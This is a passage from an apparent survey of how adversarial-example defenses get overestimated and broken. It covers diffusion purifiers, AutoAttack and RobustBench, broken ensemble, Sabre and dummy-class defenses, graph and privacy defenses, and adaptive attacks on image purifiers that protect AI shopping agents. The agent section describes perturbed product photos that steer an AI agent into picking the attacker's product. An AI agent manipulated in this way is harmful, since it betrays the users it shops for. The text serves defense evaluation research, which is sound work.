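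The original reason for using ten draws was that a login system might block an attacker after ten attempts. That doesn't justify a test with up to a thousand draws. *DiffBreak* also measures clean accuracy with a single draw. If it had given unmodified images the same thousand chances to fail, clean accuracy would presumably have been well below the 89.06% it reports for DiffPure.

Even with a majority vote, an attack can succeed by chance if the number of draws is small. If an image is misclassified in 30% of draws, at least six of ten draws will be wrong about 5% of the time, and an attacker who checks at 100 steps will almost certainly see this happen at least once. With 128 draws, a wrong majority would practically never occur. This probably explains why DiffPure did better with a vote over 128 draws than over ten, even though the attacker had a better gradient in the 128-draw test.

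The point about spam still stands despite this objection. If an attacker can retry at will and the system purifies each submission once, an image that is misclassified in 0.5% of draws is useful to the attacker, whatever the average output is. Du and colleagues measure whether the attack has changed the system's typical answer, while *DiffBreak* measures whether a persistent attacker eventually gets through. Both questions are legitimate. The any-draw rule is misleading mainly when a paper presents its result as evidence of a better attack on the classifier, or compares it with clean accuracy measured from one draw.

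### Exact gradients with many draws

Du and colleagues combined checkpointing with their scoring rule. They attacked 510 CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 8/255, using 100 steps and 20 random draws per step. The table shows accuracy averaged over 50 draws on each finished image, and both attack columns use PGD.

| Defense | Clean accuracy | BPDA | Exact gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 93.33% | 86.08% | 41.76% |
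| A diffusion purifier with discrete steps | 90.79% | 76.47% | 35.48% |
| An energy-based purifier | 84.51% | 49.80% | 6.08% |

Under a variant of PGD that adjusts its own step size, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 42.75% when averaged over 50 draws and 45.69% with one draw. Averaging therefore lowered robust accuracy a little under this attack, but under BPDA it raised it from 80.39% to 86.08%. Both effects are expected, because averaging favors the more common answer. It removes occasional correct answers when the attack makes most draws fail, and occasional errors when it doesn't.

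They also tested the other approximations. The surrogate left DiffPure at 50.59%, about 8 points above the exact gradient. The adjoint method left it at 91.67%, so it barely worked. (The reported sample size for that test is 100 images, but 91.67% isn't possible with 100. It fits 55 out of 60.) The adjoint method was also the slowest, at 23 minutes per image, compared with 18 for checkpointing and about 4 for the surrogate.

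The energy-based purifier takes 1,500 steps, and ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory after 150. Du and colleagues measured its 6.08% on a new version of the network, which they trained with a smooth activation function. The original's activation function has a second derivative of zero, so backpropagating through it gives the attacker no more information than BPDA does. The original still keeps 53.5% under BPDA. An attacker could try substituting the smooth network on the backward pass only, but they report no such test, so the original's real robustness is unknown.

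### What survives

The two sides of the scoring dispute nearly agree on DiffPure's accuracy under attack once the system averages over many draws. Du and colleagues measured about 42%, and *DiffBreak* measured 48% with a larger classifier and a majority vote over 128 draws. Purification helps, since an undefended classifier keeps almost no accuracy under such attacks. It helps less than adversarial training, which kept 66% under PGD in Lee and Kim's tests on a network the same size as the one Du's team used.

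DiffPure is more robust to attacks with a small Euclidean budget of 0.5, where its accuracy was 77.65% under exact gradients and 50 draws. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, its accuracy under attack was 22% and 34% with two classifiers, in a test of only 100 images. The original paper reported 40.93% and 44.39%.

Much of the remaining robustness seems to come from randomness. Liu and colleagues gave the attacker knowledge of the random draws and concluded that diffusion purifiers mostly evade the attack instead of removing the attacker's changes. Nie's figures are consistent with this. The version with deterministic denoising kept 39.86% robust accuracy in 2022, and better attacks have since brought the random version down to nearly the same level. Any protection that randomness provides also weakens each time the attacker tries again.

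*DiffBreak* includes another attack that changes broad areas of the image smoothly instead of altering pixels one by one. It reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to between 0% and 3.13%, even under a majority vote. The attack limits the change by how similar two images look to people, not by 8/255 per pixel, so it doesn't refute claims about that budget, but it should still concern anyone who wants to use a purifier against real attackers. *TARO* (2026) confirms the result on a related diffusion purifier, whose robust accuracy fell to 0.0%, and reports substantially better results for its own method, which optimizes the image during purification.

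Testing practice has improved, but unevenly. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) computes exact gradients and uses 200 attack steps with 20 random draws. *NADD* (2026) follows Lee and Kim's protocol and adds BPDA for comparison with older purifiers. But *PurSAMERE* (2026) reports 69.08% under BPDA as a large improvement on the previous best of 39.16%. DiffPure scored over 80% under the same kind of attack, and its score fell by about half when the attacker differentiated through the purifier.

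## A noisy ensemble that passed the standard attack suite, 2024 to 2026

Since 2020, the usual first test of a new defense has been AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks that needs no tuning. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) reported about 72% robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 for a classifier with no adversarial training, close to the accuracy of the best adversarially trained networks. Attacks designed for this defense later reduced the robust accuracy of one version to 11%.

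### Four attacks and no settings

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, observed that even teams who tried to follow published advice on testing often got it wrong. PGD works only if the tester picks a good step size, the usual cross-entropy loss can fail, and most papers tried nothing but PGD and weaker versions of it. AutoAttack makes these choices for the tester. It consists of:

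1. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss. This version of PGD sets its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the perturbation budget and halves them when fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, or when the best loss has stopped improving. After each halving it continues from the best point so far.
2. Auto-PGD with a new loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces each of nine wrong classes.
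4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries.

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it.

The new loss is called the difference of logits ratio. If $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits, its basic form is

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

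The numerator is the correct class's lead, and the denominator cancels the scale of the logits. Logits of 10, 7 and 4 give −0.5 if the first class is correct, and so do logits of 1,000, 700 and 400. Scaling up the logits, which protected defensive distillation from its first attackers, therefore doesn't change the loss. One CIFAR-10 network had 89.48% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 0.00% with the new loss.

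Each of the other attacks also fails badly in some cases where another does much better. Square Attack left one network with 71.43% accuracy, while an attack using the new loss left it with 0.53%. FAB failed completely against a k-Winners-Take-All network, which Square Attack reduced to 20.44% accuracy.

Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. For all but one, they measured lower robust accuracy than originally reported, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, their result was within 0.03 points of one that had taken 180 restarts of PGD. Running this one standard suite before publication would have exposed many of the worst overestimates. The suite also makes figures from different papers comparable, because nobody can choose unsuitable settings, on purpose or by accident.

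For randomized defenses, AutoAttack has a variant that averages 20 gradients at each step, as in EOT. Croce and Hein left out FAB because its images are only just misclassified, and a little noise reverses the misclassification. They recommend AutoAttack as the "minimal test" for a new defense, not as the strongest possible attack.

### The leaderboard

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defended classifiers, mostly by accuracy under AutoAttack. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set out its rules in a paper also called *RobustBench*. A classifier must have usable gradients, give the same answer every time it sees the same input, and run no optimization while it classifies. They excluded other defenses because no standard test could evaluate them reliably, and because unusable gradients, randomness and optimization during classification usually obstruct attacks without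 adding much robustness.

AutoAttack also checks automatically for one of the warning signs from 2018. It prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points beyond the gradient attacks, and the leaderboard marks the entry as potentially unreliable. The first entry to get this mark was a k-Winners-Take-All network. Its accuracy was 18.50% under AutoAttack and 7.40% when Square Attack ran with 30 random starts instead of one. Anyone can submit a stronger attack on a listed model, and a separate column gives the lowest known accuracy.

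In April 2026, the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for a perturbation budget of 8/255 listed 98 defended networks, none from later than 2024. Mądry's original adversarially trained network classifies 44.04% of images correctly under attack. The best network of early 2021 reaches 66.56%, and the current leader reaches 73.71%. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) introduced the current leader, whose training data included 300 million synthetic images. Ordinary classifiers get nearly 100% of unmodified CIFAR-10 images right.

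AutoAttack alone would put a different network first. *MeanSparse* (2024) takes an adversarially trained network and blocks small variations of each internal feature around its average. Where the feature is blocked, its derivative is zero, so someone attacked the network with BPDA. Three entries near the top add a component to another network on the list, which makes it possible to see what each addition achieved:

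| Addition | Original network | With the addition, AutoAttack | With the addition, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on the current leader | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on a 2023 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| A block based on differential equations, on a 2021 network | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

All three additions appear to improve robustness under AutoAttack, but the gains disappear when the attack accounts for the addition. For the differential-equation block, that attack simply transfers adversarial examples from the original network. The additions may not have made the networks worse, since the original networks were tested less thoroughly. RobustBench's automatic warning marks AutoAttack's result as potentially unreliable for the differential-equation block but not for either MeanSparse entry.

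The difference between the two columns is easy to overlook. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, calls the first MeanSparse network the most robust because of its 75.28%, although the leaderboard ranks it second. Bunzel's main finding is that robust networks are less accurate on unmodified images. The 98 networks average 87.49% on these images, about 12 points below the best ordinary classifier and 7.6 points below ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

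### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defense combines three ideas, the first of which comes from human vision. Eyes constantly make small movements, so the brain never classifies a single still frame. The defense therefore gives the network four copies of each image at once, 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels wide, all enlarged back to the original size. It adds random noise to each copy, shifts it by up to three pixels and slightly changes its contrast and color.

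The second idea is to use predictions from many layers of the network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan attached a simple classifier to each layer of an ordinary network. When an attack made the last layer classify a dog as a car, most earlier layers still classified it as a dog. Attacks on an early or middle layer also had little effect on distant layers.

CrossMax, the third idea, is the rule that combines the layers' predictions. If the defense averaged the logits, an attacker could make one layer extremely confident in the wrong class and swing the result. CrossMax limits the influence of any single layer in three steps:

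1. For each layer, subtract its highest logit from all its logits, so that its favorite class gets 0.
2. For each class, subtract the highest value that any layer now gives it.
3. For each class, take the third-highest value across the layers as the final score.

The inspiration was the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so one very high bid doesn't set the price.

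The 72% figure comes from testing a combination of three such systems on 128 images, of which it classified 92 correctly. The sampling error alone is about 4 percentage points. Fort and Lakshminarayanan used AutoAttack's variant for randomized defenses and compared the result with RobustBench's top three, although the leaderboard's rules exclude randomized classifiers. On CIFAR-100, they reported 48%, about 5 points above the best listed network. Light adversarial training raised the two figures to 78% and 51%.

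They had another reason to believe the result. When they started from a blank image and changed it without limit to make the network predict a chosen class, a recognizable picture of that class emerged, whereas attacks on ordinary networks usually produce something like static. This suggested that the gradients were informative and that the network relied on the same features people do.

### From 62% to 11%

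In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defense with its published code and attacked 100 images from each dataset at a budget of 8/255. They had no access to the larger models behind the 72%, but their AutoAttack results matched those published with the code. The table gives averages over ten runs, which typically varied by 2 to 3 points.

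| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, computed with a mean in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with further tuning | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Plain PGD beat AutoAttack, to the team's surprise. They think the number of steps explains it. The defense draws new noise at every step, so a long attack averages out some of the randomness even without EOT.

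The largest drop came when they replaced CrossMax with a simple mean of the layers' logits, which made the network much easier to attack. To test whether CrossMax was the source of the robustness, they ran the adversarial examples computed on the simplified network through the real defense. Its accuracy fell from 54.0% to 32.6%, so CrossMax had been hiding adversarial examples from the attack.

EOT matters more than its apparent contribution of 5 points suggests, because the further tuning included up to 100 random draws per step. The tuning also included a loss based on the difference between logits, like the one Carlini and Wagner used in 2016. In a separate test on 32 images, accuracy kept falling until the attack used about 100 draws, compared with the 20 used by AutoAttack's variant for randomized defenses.

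Christian Schlarmann and the inventors of AutoAttack, Croce and Hein, had also been attacking the defense before the two groups merged their results. Their attack used Auto-PGD and temporarily allowed changes of up to three times the budget, then shrank them to fit it. It reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 13.8%, close to the other group's 11.3%. The defense's original evaluation had also failed a published unit test for attacks.

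Recognizable gradients were poor evidence of robustness. Robust networks often have them, but so did ME-Net, a defense that Tramèr's team had largely broken in 2020.

### Why leaving out CrossMax helped

An invented example shows one way CrossMax can mislead an attack. Three layers score "cat", the correct answer, and "dog". Their logits favor "cat" by 4, 2 and 3. To keep the example short, the last step of CrossMax here takes the second-highest value instead of the third.

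After the first step, the score for "cat" is 0 in every layer, and the scores for "dog" are −4, −2 and −3. The second step subtracts the highest "dog" score, −2, from all three, leaving −2, 0 and −1. The second-highest values are 0 for "cat" and −1 for "dog", so "cat" wins by 1.

That margin of 1 is the third layer's lead minus the second layer's lead, 3 − 2. An attacker who follows the exact gradient shrinks it by lowering the third layer's lead and raising the second's, which makes the second layer more confident in the correct answer. The first layer doesn't affect the margin. When both leads reach 2.5, the result is a tie, and the attack can't improve on a tie while all three layers favor "cat".

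With a mean, the margin is the average lead, which is 3. The gradient now lowers all three leads together. Once two of the three layers favor "dog", CrossMax outputs "dog" too, so the attack on the mean also defeats CrossMax.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's experiments show signs of this problem. They combined ten ordinary, undefended networks and attacked the combination at a budget of 4/255. Accuracy was 4% when they took the median of the logits, 22% when they applied both subtraction steps before the median, and 0% when they reversed the order of those two steps. They concluded that the rule adds robustness, but the increase from 4% to 22% could also have come from the subtractions' effect on the gradient.

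Differentiating through every component, including CrossMax, would have made the defense look far more robust than it is. Tramèr's team had also left out steps when attacking the error-correcting-code defense in 2020, but unlike CrossMax, those steps never affected the predicted class. Zhang's team removed CrossMax from both the forward and backward passes, whereas BPDA keeps a component on the forward pass and approximates it only on the backward pass.

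The result is still valid because the team ran the finished images through the complete defense. The attack also took the defense into account, differentiating through the layer classifiers and the noisy copies at several resolutions. The team dropped CrossMax from the attack because they had seen how it affected the search.

### The attackers' own bug

The attackers first published different figures. In November 2024, Zhang, Carlini, Tramèr and Kristina Nikolić reported that an adaptive attack had reduced the defense's accuracy to nearly zero. Fort tried to reproduce this with his own code, which tracked the size of the changes, and got inconsistent results. He then read the attackers' code and found the mistake, which he describes in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025).

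The attack ran PGD in several rounds, each of which kept every pixel within 8/255 of that round's starting image. But each round after the first started from the previous round's output instead of the original photograph, so the changes accumulated. The largest change Fort measured was 8/255 after one round, 15.8/255 after two, 23.6/255 after three and about 30.5/255 after four.

Zhang agreed with this assessment by email on December 10, 2024, and Tramèr publicly called it "an unfortunate mistake" two days later. The corrected paper thanks Fort for finding the bug.

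The corrected paper says that the changes were 10 times larger than allowed, while Fort says up to 20 times. Fort's figure is the theoretical maximum. The attackers' own formula limits the change to 8/255 times the number of rounds, and the code ran 20 rounds by default, which gives 160/255. The largest change in the example image Fort shows is 83/255, about 10 times the budget, which matches the corrected paper's figure. Either way, the original result doesn't show how robust the defense is within a budget of 8/255.

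For the corrected paper, Zhang's team saved the finished images to disk and scored them with a separate script that contained only the original defense and data. Comparing the saved images with the original photographs immediately reveals an excess like this one.

The defense is still less robust under the corrected attacks than originally claimed. Fort himself measured a preliminary accuracy of just over 20% on CIFAR-100 with attacks that respected the budget. He used a stronger version of the defense, with predictions from all 54 layers. That accuracy is higher than the 13.8% in the corrected paper but less than half of the original 48%. The three-system combination that scored 72% uses the same noise and rule, but nobody has published an adaptive attack on it.

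Fort also questions whether all the successful attacks should count. At a lecture in Lausanne, he showed the audience two attacked images, a house that the network classified as a road and a sea that it classified as a mountain, with a short list of possible answers. Most people chose the same answers as the network. If a change turns one object into another, the network's new answer is correct. But two selected images, each 32 pixels wide, are weak evidence that this happens often. Zhang and colleagues found that some of their adversarial changes resembled the new class and others didn't.

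### Four versions of Sabre

The attackers' bug made a defense look weaker than it was, whereas a bug on the defenders' side earlier in 2024 made Sabre look stronger. Sabre is a preprocessing defense accepted that year by the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference. Its inventors reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded only 11% of the time at a budget of 8/255.

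In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) identified results in the Sabre paper that no correct evaluation could produce. Sabre's reported accuracy was about 92.66% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, which lets an attacker turn every image gray. On a speech dataset, its reported accuracy rose from 83.57% on unmodified recordings to 95.68% under PGD. Carlini had GPT-4 point out these problems after giving it a checklist of good practice and telling it which part of the paper to examine.

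Sabre is differentiable, but one line of code in its inventors' tests applied BPDA, which replaced the exact gradient with that of the identity function. When Carlini removed BPDA, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%. The inventors accepted this result and changed the code, but Carlini broke the new version. They changed it twice more, and he broke it each time.

| Version | Why the attack failed | Carlini's change | CIFAR-10 accuracy afterwards |
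|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BPDA replaced a usable gradient | Remove BPDA | 0% |
| 2 | A rounding function had a slope with the wrong sign | Add BPDA | 0% |
| 3 | Rounding to eight levels made the gradient zero | Skip the rounding during the attack | 0% |
| 4 | PGD raised accuracy to 100% | Step in the opposite direction | 4% |

The second version was meant to round pixel values in a differentiable way. Its rounding function jumps up at regular intervals but slopes slightly down in between, like the one-variable example for k-Winners-Take-All, so the gradient exists almost everywhere but points away from the adversarial examples. Carlini calls this the most extreme gradient masking he has seen.

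On MNIST, the second version of Sabre rounded every pixel to black or white, and Carlini's attack succeeded on only 21% of images. That robustness came from the rounding. Earlier work had found a 13% success rate against rounding alone, so the rest of Sabre seems to have made the model less robust.

Using BPDA ruined the test of the first version but fixed the test of the second. Whether to use it depends on how useful the true gradient is, which a tester can check by trying both. Carlini trained the CIFAR-10 network for the second version himself because the inventors had not yet released one. For the last two versions, he attacked the inventors' own networks.

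### An extra output for every class

AutoAttack can also fail against a deterministic network with good gradients. A 2024 defense by Wang and colleagues gives the network two outputs for each class, a real one and a "dummy". During adversarial training, the network learns to classify an ordinary image of a cat as "cat" and an adversarially altered one as "dummy cat". In use, the system converts "dummy cat" back to "cat", so both answers are correct.

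The aim was to improve the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy by no longer requiring the network to put altered and unaltered images in the same class. On CIFAR-10, one version had 88.81% clean accuracy and 58.61% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) explain why this second figure is misleading. Standard attacks try to push the logit of the correct class, $z_y$, below some other logit. The easiest logit to raise is usually that of the correct class's dummy, since the network has learned to assign altered images to that dummy. Suppose an attack lowers "cat" from 5 to 2 and raises "dummy cat" from 3 to 6, while "dog" stays at 1. The attack has succeeded by its own criterion, but the system still outputs "cat".

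AutoAttack's targeted attacks don't fully solve this. They try to raise a chosen wrong class above the correct one, and can do so while the dummy stays above both. With $K$ real classes, and the dummy of class $y$ at position $y+K$, an attack has to make this margin negative:

$$\max(z_y,\, z_{y+K}) \;-\; \max_{i \notin \{y,\, y+K\}} z_i.$$

Yu and colleagues attack the outputs for the real class and its dummy at once. Their loss is a weighted sum of a cross-entropy term for each, and the weight shifts smoothly towards whichever logit is higher. A version that switched abruptly between the two terms was weaker, probably because lowering one output lets the other rise.

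The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for three kinds of adversarial training, each combined with dummy classes.

| Training method | AutoAttack, 4,900 steps | New attack, 100 steps | New attack, 1,000 steps with targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 58.61% | 32.01% | 29.52% |
| MART | 50.18% | 40.65% | 39.83% |
| Consistency training | 57.18% | 34.04% | 31.32% |

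Against the first network, the new attack beat AutoAttack's final result after three steps. AutoAttack fell short because maximizing its loss didn't guarantee a wrong answer, not because anything blocked the gradient. Tramèr's team had found the same fault in the original attack on asymmetrical adversarial training.

Yu and colleagues write that such defenses "strategically exploit" the weaknesses of standard tests, but their experiments give no evidence of intent. The dummy classes do seem to reduce robustness. An adversarially trained network of similar size on RobustBench, built mainly for fast training, keeps 43.21% accuracy under AutoAttack. Among the networks with dummy classes, the best kept 39.83% under the new attack, and the one that had scored highest under AutoAttack came last.

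## The same error outside image classification

Researchers have found similar overestimates in systems that take graphs, web pages or text as input, and in defenses that protect privacy instead of accuracy. In each area, a convincing test needs an attacker who knows the defense. But differentiating through the defense isn't always the best way to use that knowledge, and for language models it often works poorly.

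### Edges instead of pixels

A graph neural network classifies each node of a graph using the node's own features and those of its neighbors. In Cora ML, a common test graph, the nodes are 2,485 scientific papers, the edges are 5,069 citations between them, and the task is to assign each paper to one of seven topics. Attackers add or delete edges, and the perturbation budget is the number of edges they may change.

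In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2022), Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues sorted 49 published defenses by approach and chose seven popular ones before running any experiments. Researchers had tested nearly all such defenses with oblivious attacks, usually computed on an ordinary graph convolutional network (GCN).

An edge in a graph either exists or doesn't, so an attacker can't change it slightly. Attacks usually get around this by letting every possible edge (about 3.1 million in Cora ML) take any value between 0 and 1 during the search. The network treats a value of 0.3 as a weak connection, which gives the attacker a gradient even for edges that don't exist yet. After each PGD step, the attack shrinks the changes until their sum fits the budget. At the end, it treats each change as the probability of flipping that edge, samples 100 graphs that respect the budget,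 and keeps the most damaging one. Some of the damage may disappear when fractional edges become whole ones.

A small example shows what happens when the attacker leaves out the defense. Suppose a model averages a node's own score with its neighbors' scores, and a positive average means a correct answer. The node has a score of 1, and so does its only neighbor. If the attacker adds an edge of weight $p$ to a node with score $s$, the average and its slope at $p = 0$ are

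$$m(p) = \frac{2 + ps}{2 + p}, \qquad m'(0) = \frac{s - 1}{2}.$$

The attacker may add one edge, either to node A (score −5) or to node B (score −3). The slope is −3 for A and −2 for B, so the attacker picks A, and the average falls from 1 to −1. Suppose a defense deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar features, and A is dissimilar but B is not. The defense deletes the edge to A, and the answer is correct again. An attacker who differentiates through the defense gets a slope of 0 for A and −2 for B, so they pick B. The average then falls to −1/3, and the answer is wrong.

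One of the seven defenses, Jaccard-GCN, works this way, and Mujkanovic and colleagues needed only half an hour for a first successful attack on it, compared with three days for SVD-GCN. SVD-GCN replaces the graph with a simplified version, and the gradient of that step is too unstable to use. For the attack, the researchers substituted a smoother function that estimates how much of each change will survive the simplification. They then tested the finished graphs on the real defense.

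The table gives scores on Cora ML for attacks that alter the graph after training. The scores summarize accuracy over a range of budgets. A score of 0 means the network does no better than a model that ignores the edges, and 1 means perfect accuracy.

| Defense | What it does | Attack built on the undefended GCN | Attack built for the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Jaccard-GCN | Deletes edges between dissimilar nodes | 0.31 | 0.18 |
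| SVD-GCN | Simplifies the graph | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| RGCN | Gives uncertain features less weight | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| ProGNN | Learns a cleaner graph during training | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| GNNGuard | Weakens edges between dissimilar nodes in every layer | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| GRAND | Trains on copies with features deleted at random | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Soft-Median-GDC | Replaces the average over neighbors with a kind of median | 0.40 | 0.29 |

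All seven defenses look better than no defense under the fixed attack. Under attacks built for them, three do worse than no defense, three do about the same, and only Soft-Median-GDC is clearly better. Across all the tests, including attacks before training and attacks on single nodes, adaptive attacks lowered the scores by 40% on average. The comparison may still favor the defenses, because many researchers have spent years improving attacks on the undefended GCN.

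Gradients weren't always the best tool here either. For attacks on a single node, the strongest method was often to try every possible edge change near the target and keep the most damaging one. This needs only the defended network's outputs. Trying every change would take far too long in an attack on a whole large graph, but gradient attacks can work at that scale by considering a random subset of edges at a time. The 2023 version of *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* includes such a test on a graph with 169,000 nodes and about 14 billion possible edges. A defense similar to Jaccard-GCN helped against a fixed attack, but against an adaptive one it did slightly worse than no defense.

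The same error occurs with graph foundation models, which are pretrained to work on graphs from many fields. Kumar and Mishra (2026), in *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation*, measured attack success as the share of a model's accuracy that the attack removes. Standardizing one model's internal representation lowered attack success from 0.38 to 0.11, but it rose to 0.39 when the attacker differentiated through the standardization. Detecting attacks worked better than resisting them, because an attacker could evade their detector on the same model only by reducing attack success from 0.37 to 0.12.

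Testing habits have changed slowly in this field. *RGDM*, a graph defense from November 2026, still describes attacking first and defending afterwards as the widely adopted procedure, and uses it in its main experiments. An appendix also tests the defense against an attacker who knows it. Against this attacker, RGDM's improvement over the method it builds on remains statistically significant on every dataset, which is better evidence than most earlier graph defenses had.

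*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) found only marginal differences between the fixed and adaptive versions of one gradient attack, which seems to contradict the 2022 results. But it left out attacks tailored to each defense's mechanism, on the assumption that attackers don't know which defense they face. A generic gradient attack on a defense like SVD-GCN fails because the gradient is bad, so a small difference between the two versions is weak evidence that such a defense works.

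### Privacy under a badly tuned attack

A model inversion attack leaks information about the training data instead of causing a wrong label. The attacker has a face recognition model and tries to reconstruct recognizable images of the people in its training data. A generator network turns a list of numbers into a face, and the attacker adjusts the numbers until the face recognition model is confident that the face belongs to the chosen person. The measured leakage is the share of reconstructed faces that a separate classifier recognizes as the right person. This is a lower bound on what an attacker could extract, so a weak attack makes a model look more private than it is.

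Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) noticed in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* that researchers usually test privacy defenses with one attack, using its published loss and learning rate. Smith et al. replaced the loss with one of two others and multiplied the learning rate by ten. The table shows leakage for one network design trained on FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity photographs.

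| Defense | Fixed attack | Strongest of three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| NegLS, which weakens the attacker's gradients | 10.5% | 69.2% |
| TL-DMI, which uses transfer learning | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| Trap-MID, which builds in trapdoors for the attack | 40.1% | 87.3% |

The undefended model also leaks more under the new attacks, so the fair comparison is between each defense and no defense under those attacks. NegLS appeared to prevent 87% of the leakage but prevents at most 29%. Trap-MID's measured reduction in leakage fell from 51% to 10%. TL-DMI still prevents about half of the leakage.

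The fixed attack already differentiated through the entire defended model, so this error resembles the 2015 test of defensive distillation more than an oblivious attack. One of the replacement losses also prevents a vanishing gradient. With ordinary cross-entropy, the gradient for the target person's logit disappears as the model's probability for that person approaches the label of 1, and the face stops improving. The replacement raises the label to about 1.05, which leaves a gradient of about −0.05 even when the probability reaches 1. This loss was the strongest for most models, though ordinary cross-entropy beat it on a few.

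Smith and colleagues call these attacks adaptive, but they applied the same changes to every model, so an attack designed against a specific defense might extract more. The size of the error also depends on the data. On CelebA, another face dataset, leakage from NegLS rose only from 34.0% to 35.9%.

Privacy tests also need a judge to decide whether the attack succeeded, a problem that image classification mostly avoids. When Smith and colleagues replaced the standard judge with an adversarially trained one and scored the same reconstructed faces, measured leakage rose from 43.0% to 90.1% for one adversarially trained model and fell from 82.3% to 46.3% for the undefended model. They conclude that the standard judge underestimates leakage, but on FaceScrub this is true mainly for adversarially trained models.

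They also found that models more robust to adversarial examples tend to leak more training data. Defenses such as NegLS had looked like exceptions, partly because the fixed attack worked poorly on them.

### Web pages seen by AI agents

An AI agent that shops online looks at images of web pages, and any seller can upload a slightly altered product photo. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests defenses that clean the page before the agent sees it. The agent uses Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that reads images and text, to pick a requested product from five on a page. The attacker may change the photo of one wrong product by up to 64/255 per pixel value. People can see a change that large, but the product remains recognizable.

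The fixed attacks use the agent's model but not the defense. Some are also designed to work after ordinary web processing, including random compression, resizing, noise and blur. The adaptive attack starts from a fixed attack's result and takes 60 more steps through the defense. It uses BPDA for JPEG compression and averages over two random draws per step for defenses that add noise. The table shows how often the agent still picks the right product under the worst attack for each page, with 95% intervals in brackets.

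| Defense | Pages | Fixed attacks | With the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 60 | 40.0% [28.3, 51.7] | 8.3% [1.7, 16.7] |
| Added noise | 60 | 39.6% [28.3, 51.3] | 12.1% [5.0, 20.0] |
| Diffusion purifier (Divide-and-Conquer) | 60 | 87.5% [79.2, 94.2] | 57.5% [45.0, 70.0] |
| The same purifier with more noise | 60 | 89.2% [81.7, 95.8] | 80.8% [70.8, 90.0] |
| Diffusion purifier that estimates how much noise to use (SSNI) | 20 | 45.0% [25.0, 65.0] | 30.0% [10.0, 50.0] |
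| Diffusion purifier with a stopping rule (DiffCAP) | 20 | 25.0% [10.0, 45.0] | 10.0% [0.0, 25.0] |

8.3% of 60 pages is five pages, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the drops for JPEG and noise are too large to be chance. The 20-page results are much less informative.

Lin and colleagues attribute most of the original robustness of JPEG and noise to the attacker's ignorance of the defense. But a better search without any knowledge of the defense could account for most of JPEG's fall from 40.0% to 8.3%. When they added one more standard attack, still computed on the undefended model, the Divide-and-Conquer purifier kept 86.7%, 70.0 points more than the best of three lightweight defenses. JPEG was one of the three, so it kept at most 16.7%.

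The two versions of Divide-and-Conquer do much better here than JPEG or noise, but their figures may still be too high. The attack used exact gradients, as in the best tests of purifiers on ordinary images. When Lin and colleagues ran it on 20 pages with 180 steps instead of 60 and one more restart, the first version's accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 95%, while a simpler diffusion purifier's fell from 95% to 80%. On ten pages, the first version's accuracy was 70% at a budget of 8/255 and 75% at 24/255. Accuracy that doesn't fall as the budget grows is one of the 2018 warning signs, though ten pages are too few to establish a problem.

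*Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (Seip and Hein, 2026) attacked a shopping agent with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The agent picked the attacker's product 93.3% of the time without a defense and 21.6% of the time with JPEG compression. Chance would give 20% with five products, so JPEG seemed to stop the attack completely. Optimizing the attack through the compression raised the rate to 53.3%, which means JPEG gives some protection, but far less than the non-adaptive test suggested.

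### Language models and discrete text

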